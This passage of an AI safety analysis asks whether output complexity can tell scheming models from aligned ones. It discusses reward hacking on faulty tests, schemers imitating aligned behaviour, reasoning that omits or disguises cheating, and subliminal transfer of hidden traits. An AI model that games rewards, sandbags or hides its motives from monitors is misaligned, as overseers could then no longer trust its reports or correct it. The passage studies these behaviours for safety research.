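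The results are less certain than the large numbers make them look. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified all three correctly on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. If two copies behave alike, the original model may not care about its grader, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. The rise during training comes from a single run. More capable models might also notice that someone had altered their beliefs.

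The method also can't distinguish a schemer from a sycophant, since both follow the grader's preferences as long as the grader has power over them. Their behaviour should differ once the grader loses that power, but testing this would require convincing the model that the grader had lost it.

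## The objection that the two models' training outputs are not identical

A schemer and an aligned model are sure to be equally complex on output-based measures only if they give the same outputs on every training input, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would. Faulty scoring may reward cheating that an aligned model refuses to do. Where several outputs earn the same score, the two models may pick different ones. They may also write different reasoning before the same answer, or leave faint traces of their goals in ordinary outputs. Any of these differences can make the measured complexity differ, and some may help developers detect a schemer, but none is a general reason to expect the aligned model's outputs to be simpler.

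### Rewards that pay for cheating

The *behavioural selection model* is a way to predict which motives reinforcement learning produces. It treats a network's behaviour as the result of many motives with different amounts of influence. Each motive favours certain actions, and training strengthens the motives whose actions earn a high reward. One can therefore predict whether a motive will survive by estimating how much reward its favoured actions would earn.

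Suppose a coding model earns points for each test its program passes, and some of the tests are incorrect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of model that would earn close to the maximum score: fitness-seekers, schemers and tuned mixtures of motives. A *fitness-seeker*'s goal is reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves. A tuned mixture has several narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing graders, in proportions that happen to earn full reward. All three would write programs that pass even the incorrect tests. A model that simply aims to write correct code would lose those points.

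In this case the aligned model and the schemer produce different outputs in training, so the complexity of those outputs can differ too. But the reward already separates the two models, and training favours the schemer because it gets more reward by cheating.

Simplicity could instead favor the model that gives the intended outputs. If 2% of 10,000 tasks have wrong tests, and these follow no pattern, specifying where the cheating model departs from the intended outputs takes up to about 1,400 bits, not counting the altered code. But scoring faults often follow a pattern. If a grader gives full marks to any answer that contains a certain phrase, a model that repeats only that phrase has far simpler outputs than one that answers the questions.

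The difference may also not last. Developers who notice the cheating can correct the tests or use *inoculation prompting*, in which they instruct the model in the training prompt to exploit the scoring. An aligned model that follows this instruction cheats too, so its outputs can match the schemer's again. Redwood Research thinks inoculation prompting can let a model with aligned motives get close to the maximum reward. It also warns that training against visible cheating may leave developers with a model that hides its motives better.

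A schemer might even accept a lower reward. In what Redwood calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training in an isolated container, including the chance to set its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because accepting would reveal its misalignment. An aligned model would presumably refuse too, so the schemer matches it by giving up reward. Similarly, a schemer that expects developers to discard any model they catch cheating might write honest code and lose the same points as an aligned model, so the two would tie exactly despite the faulty tests.

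Getting the maximum reward is not always the best way to gain influence over the trained model. Some reinforcement learning algorithms limit how much one step can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Once a step reaches that limit, more reward does not reinforce the action further.

Because the three kinds of model earn about the same reward, *Fitness-Seekers* concludes that something other than behaviour must determine which one training produces. One of its suggestions, like Carlsmith's, is that a schemer might lose the goal behind its good behaviour. This argument concerns the network's internals, as one would expect if the training outputs cannot settle the question.

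### Equal reward and equal output

Two models can earn the same reward with different outputs. If each of $N$ training inputs has $k$ outputs that earn the maximum reward, then $k^N$ different tables of outputs earn the maximum reward overall. Specifying one of these tables can take up to $N\log_2 k$ bits. With a million inputs and two such outputs for each, two models that earn the maximum reward could differ in complexity by about a million bits.

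A model's motives can influence choices that the scoring ignores. For example, a programmer can often write the same calculation as a for-loop or as a more compact list comprehension, and both pass the same tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied their method of contrasting invented documents to such style choices in versions of o3. The gap between the two copies' styles, measured in the grader's favour, tended to grow during reinforcement learning. When the documents instead set users against company leadership, without mentioning the grader, the gap stayed near zero. In another test, a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 percentage points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

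So equal reward certainly doesn't guarantee a tie. But two aligned models can also differ in style, and a capable schemer can copy whichever style an aligned model uses. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of top-scoring tables that some aligned model could produce, and $\mathcal S$ the set that some schemer could produce. If a schemer can imitate any aligned model, then $\mathcal A$ is part of $\mathcal S$, and for any output-based measure $C$,

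$$\min_{t\in\mathcal S} C(t)\;\le\;\min_{t\in\mathcal A} C(t).$$

The simplest table that a schemer can produce is therefore at least as simple as the simplest one that an aligned model can produce. If the scoring never rewards cheating, the two sets of tables may well be the same, in which case their simplest tables are equally simple. If it does reward cheating, schemers can produce more tables than aligned models can. A bias that picked the simplest top-scoring table would never rule out schemers, though it could rule out aligned models.

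In the three-bit network, the comparison can go either way for particular models. Suppose the grader accepts either answer when the task digits $ab$ are 01. The monitored outputs 0011 (the rule "$a$") and 0111 (the rule "$a$ or $b$") both get full marks. The second has lower label entropy, 0.81 bits instead of 1, but the first has a shorter expression. Either an aligned model or a schemer could produce either set of outputs, so neither measure consistently favours one kind of model.

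This argument concerns what each kind of model could do. Training does not always find the simplest table of outputs, and in practice schemers might tend to produce more complex outputs than aligned models do. But showing this would require evidence about how schemers choose among outputs that earn the same reward, and the fact that the rewards are equal is not evidence of that.

### Written reasoning as output

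If the reasoning a language model writes before it answers (its *chain of thought*) counts as output, the two models' outputs may differ even when they take the same action. An aligned model might write that it will follow a policy because its developers want it to, and a schemer might write that a reviewer is watching, as the models in the experiments by Hadida and colleagues often did. The bound for nearly equal outputs doesn't help, because the reasoning could differ on every input.

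A model's reasoning can change while its action stays the same. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) followed a model during reinforcement learning with a faulty reward and compared its reasoning about a fixed set of cheating solutions. At step 40, the model's reasoning showed it treating the solution as correct in 82% of cases and admitting that it was wrong in 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. Reasoning about how to exploit the reward also appeared about 60 steps before the model began to cheat regularly, which provided some warning.

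In one example, a user asked a late training version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues consider written reasoning a poor way to measure motives systematically, since a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

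How much the reasoning reveals depends on the task. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both measures when the problems were hard. This fits earlier work, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which observed that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. But a model can write out every step of a solution without mentioning why it chose to solve the problem, and a schemer may be able to decide to behave well without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues also say that their method measures how models reason by default and can't replace tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring.

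Other experiments give models a hint towards an answer and check whether they mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of outputs from 12 open-weight models, which found that 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers acknowledged the hint. Whether two models count as giving the same output can therefore depend heavily on whether the reasoning counts as output. The same paper cites an Anthropic study in which the reasoning mentioned some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

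A model's reasoning can also be misleading about cheating. In the coding experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), models submitted code that exploited the scoring, and their reasoning left this out or presented it as legitimate, even though they could recognise the same tricks as cheating. In the reinforcement learning experiment, direct probes showed that the model recognised ways to exploit the reward, but about a third of this recognition was missing from its reasoning.

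Even honest reasoning about a grader may not reveal a schemer, because a sycophant and a schemer could both write that they want a good score. The critical post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who reported the growth of such reasoning in o3, acknowledging that it may be hard to classify as "terminal rather than instrumental".

This evidence may also disappear if training scores it. If developers reward only the final action, the two models can keep writing different reasoning, but the reward does not directly favour either. If developers also penalise suspicious reasoning, a schemer has a reason to write what an aligned model would write, which brings back the tie. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* cites a 2026 finding that penalising models for disclosing their cheating can lead them to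 disguise it.

A small amount of such training may do little harm. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally scored the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative, and aims not to score reasoning in future. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

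The aligned model's reasoning might well be simpler, since it doesn't need to cover what would happen if the model were caught. This is probably the best argument that its outputs would be simpler. But an aligned model may also write about its instructions, its developers' wishes and the harm a mistake could do, so a schemer that leaves out its motives could write the shorter text. Nobody seems to have compared the complexity of the two kinds of reasoning.

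### Subliminal learning

Even outputs that have nothing to do with a model's goals can contain information about them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model acquires another's trait from unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
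2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often says "cat".

The size of the effect varies greatly with the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal only 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all the weights, but 87% of the time when they adjusted only a very small set of added weights. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect depends on such restricted training, but Feng and colleagues also produced it by adjusting all the weights on 500,000 lists.

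More complex traits can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student only on number sequences. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess. The student attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

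The French experiment is the most relevant to schemers because the teacher's trait is conditional. The teacher's outputs contained information about the trait even on inputs that didn't trigger it. A schemer's harmless outputs in training might likewise contain traces of what it would do elsewhere.

### Why shared starting weights matter

The original explanation for subliminal learning assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. Let $L$ be a loss that measures how poorly a model displays the trait, and suppose the teacher takes one small step that reduces it, so that its weights change by $\varepsilon\Delta$ with $\Delta=-\nabla L(\theta_0)$. On an unrelated input, the teacher's outputs then change by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference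 between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. With a step size of $\eta$, its trait loss changes by about

$$-\,\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\;\le\;0.$$

To a first approximation, copying the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the trait, or at least not away from it. A student that starts from different weights has a different $J$ and trait gradient, so the result no longer follows.

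*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether this persists over many training steps. The networks had ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student, with the same starting weights, learned only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give 10%.

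The researchers repeated this while removing the part of each training step that also improved digit classification. The student copied the three extra outputs about as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. The two students therefore had nearly equal training errors, though only one had the trait. So although the teacher's outputs carried the trait, how well a student copied them did not show whether it had acquired the trait.

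Shared starting weights greatly help a student model pick up its teacher's preference, but they are not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) looked at students whose preference for the teacher's favorite animal exceeded that of every control. Among these students, the median increase in the probability of naming that animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, and 0.8 points when the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data.

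### Detecting a motive and comparing complexity

The subliminal learning experiments show that a cat-loving model and an ordinary one assign slightly different probabilities to lists of numbers, even when both follow the instructions perfectly. Real models therefore probably rarely assign exactly the same probabilities. The experiments do not show that two models with exactly the same training outputs could pass on different traits. If two teachers gave every possible output the same probability, their data would have the same distribution, and students could not learn a difference from it.

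Such differences can in principle reveal a motive. Let $D$ be the average KL divergence, in bits, between a schemer's output probabilities and an aligned model's. Each of the schemer's outputs then provides on average $D$ bits of evidence that it came from the schemer. Starting from even odds, a tester who knew both sets of probabilities would need about $20/D$ outputs to reach odds of a million to one. If $D$ is 0.001 bits, this is 20,000 outputs. In practice, a developer has one model of unknown motives and no aligned copy to compare it with. Training a student model on its outputs might amplify the differences, but a student that inherited scheming would have a reason to hide it when questioned.

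The traces are sometimes easy to measure. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in three small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Most of the information in the OLMo models' case was therefore probably in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

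But outputs can differ in a way that reveals a motive without differing in complexity. In the three-bit example, flipping every bit of the outputs 0011 gives 1100. The two tables disagree on every input, so a single output can tell them apart. Yet they have the same label entropy, average sensitivity and Lempel-Ziv complexity, and their Kolmogorov complexities differ by at most the few bits needed to describe the flip.

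Where the outputs do differ in complexity, either model's could be more complex. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) argues that the link between a trait and the numbers a model produces is mostly accidental. Adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the trait pass on more strongly, by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. If the link is accidental, we have no reason to expect a model with a bad goal to produce more complex numbers than a model with a good one.

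Penalizing large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect, which led Feng and colleagues to propose that a hidden preference is a simple change to the student. But this concerns the simplicity of the change in weights, not of the number lists. It also doesn't favour aligned models, since the simple change was whichever one the teacher's data contained.

Whether the scores tie therefore depends on what the two models share in training:

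| What the two models share | Do their output-based scores tie? |
|---|---|
| The same probability for every output, including reasoning if it counts | Exactly |
| The same outputs on all but a few inputs | Approximately for Kolmogorov complexity, within the bound given earlier |
| Slightly different probabilities for each output | Approximately, if the measure changes gradually with the probabilities |
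| The same actions after different reasoning | Exactly for the actions alone, but not in general with the reasoning |
| The same reward for different outputs | Not in general |
| Different rewards because only one model cheats | Not in general, and the reward favours the model that cheats |
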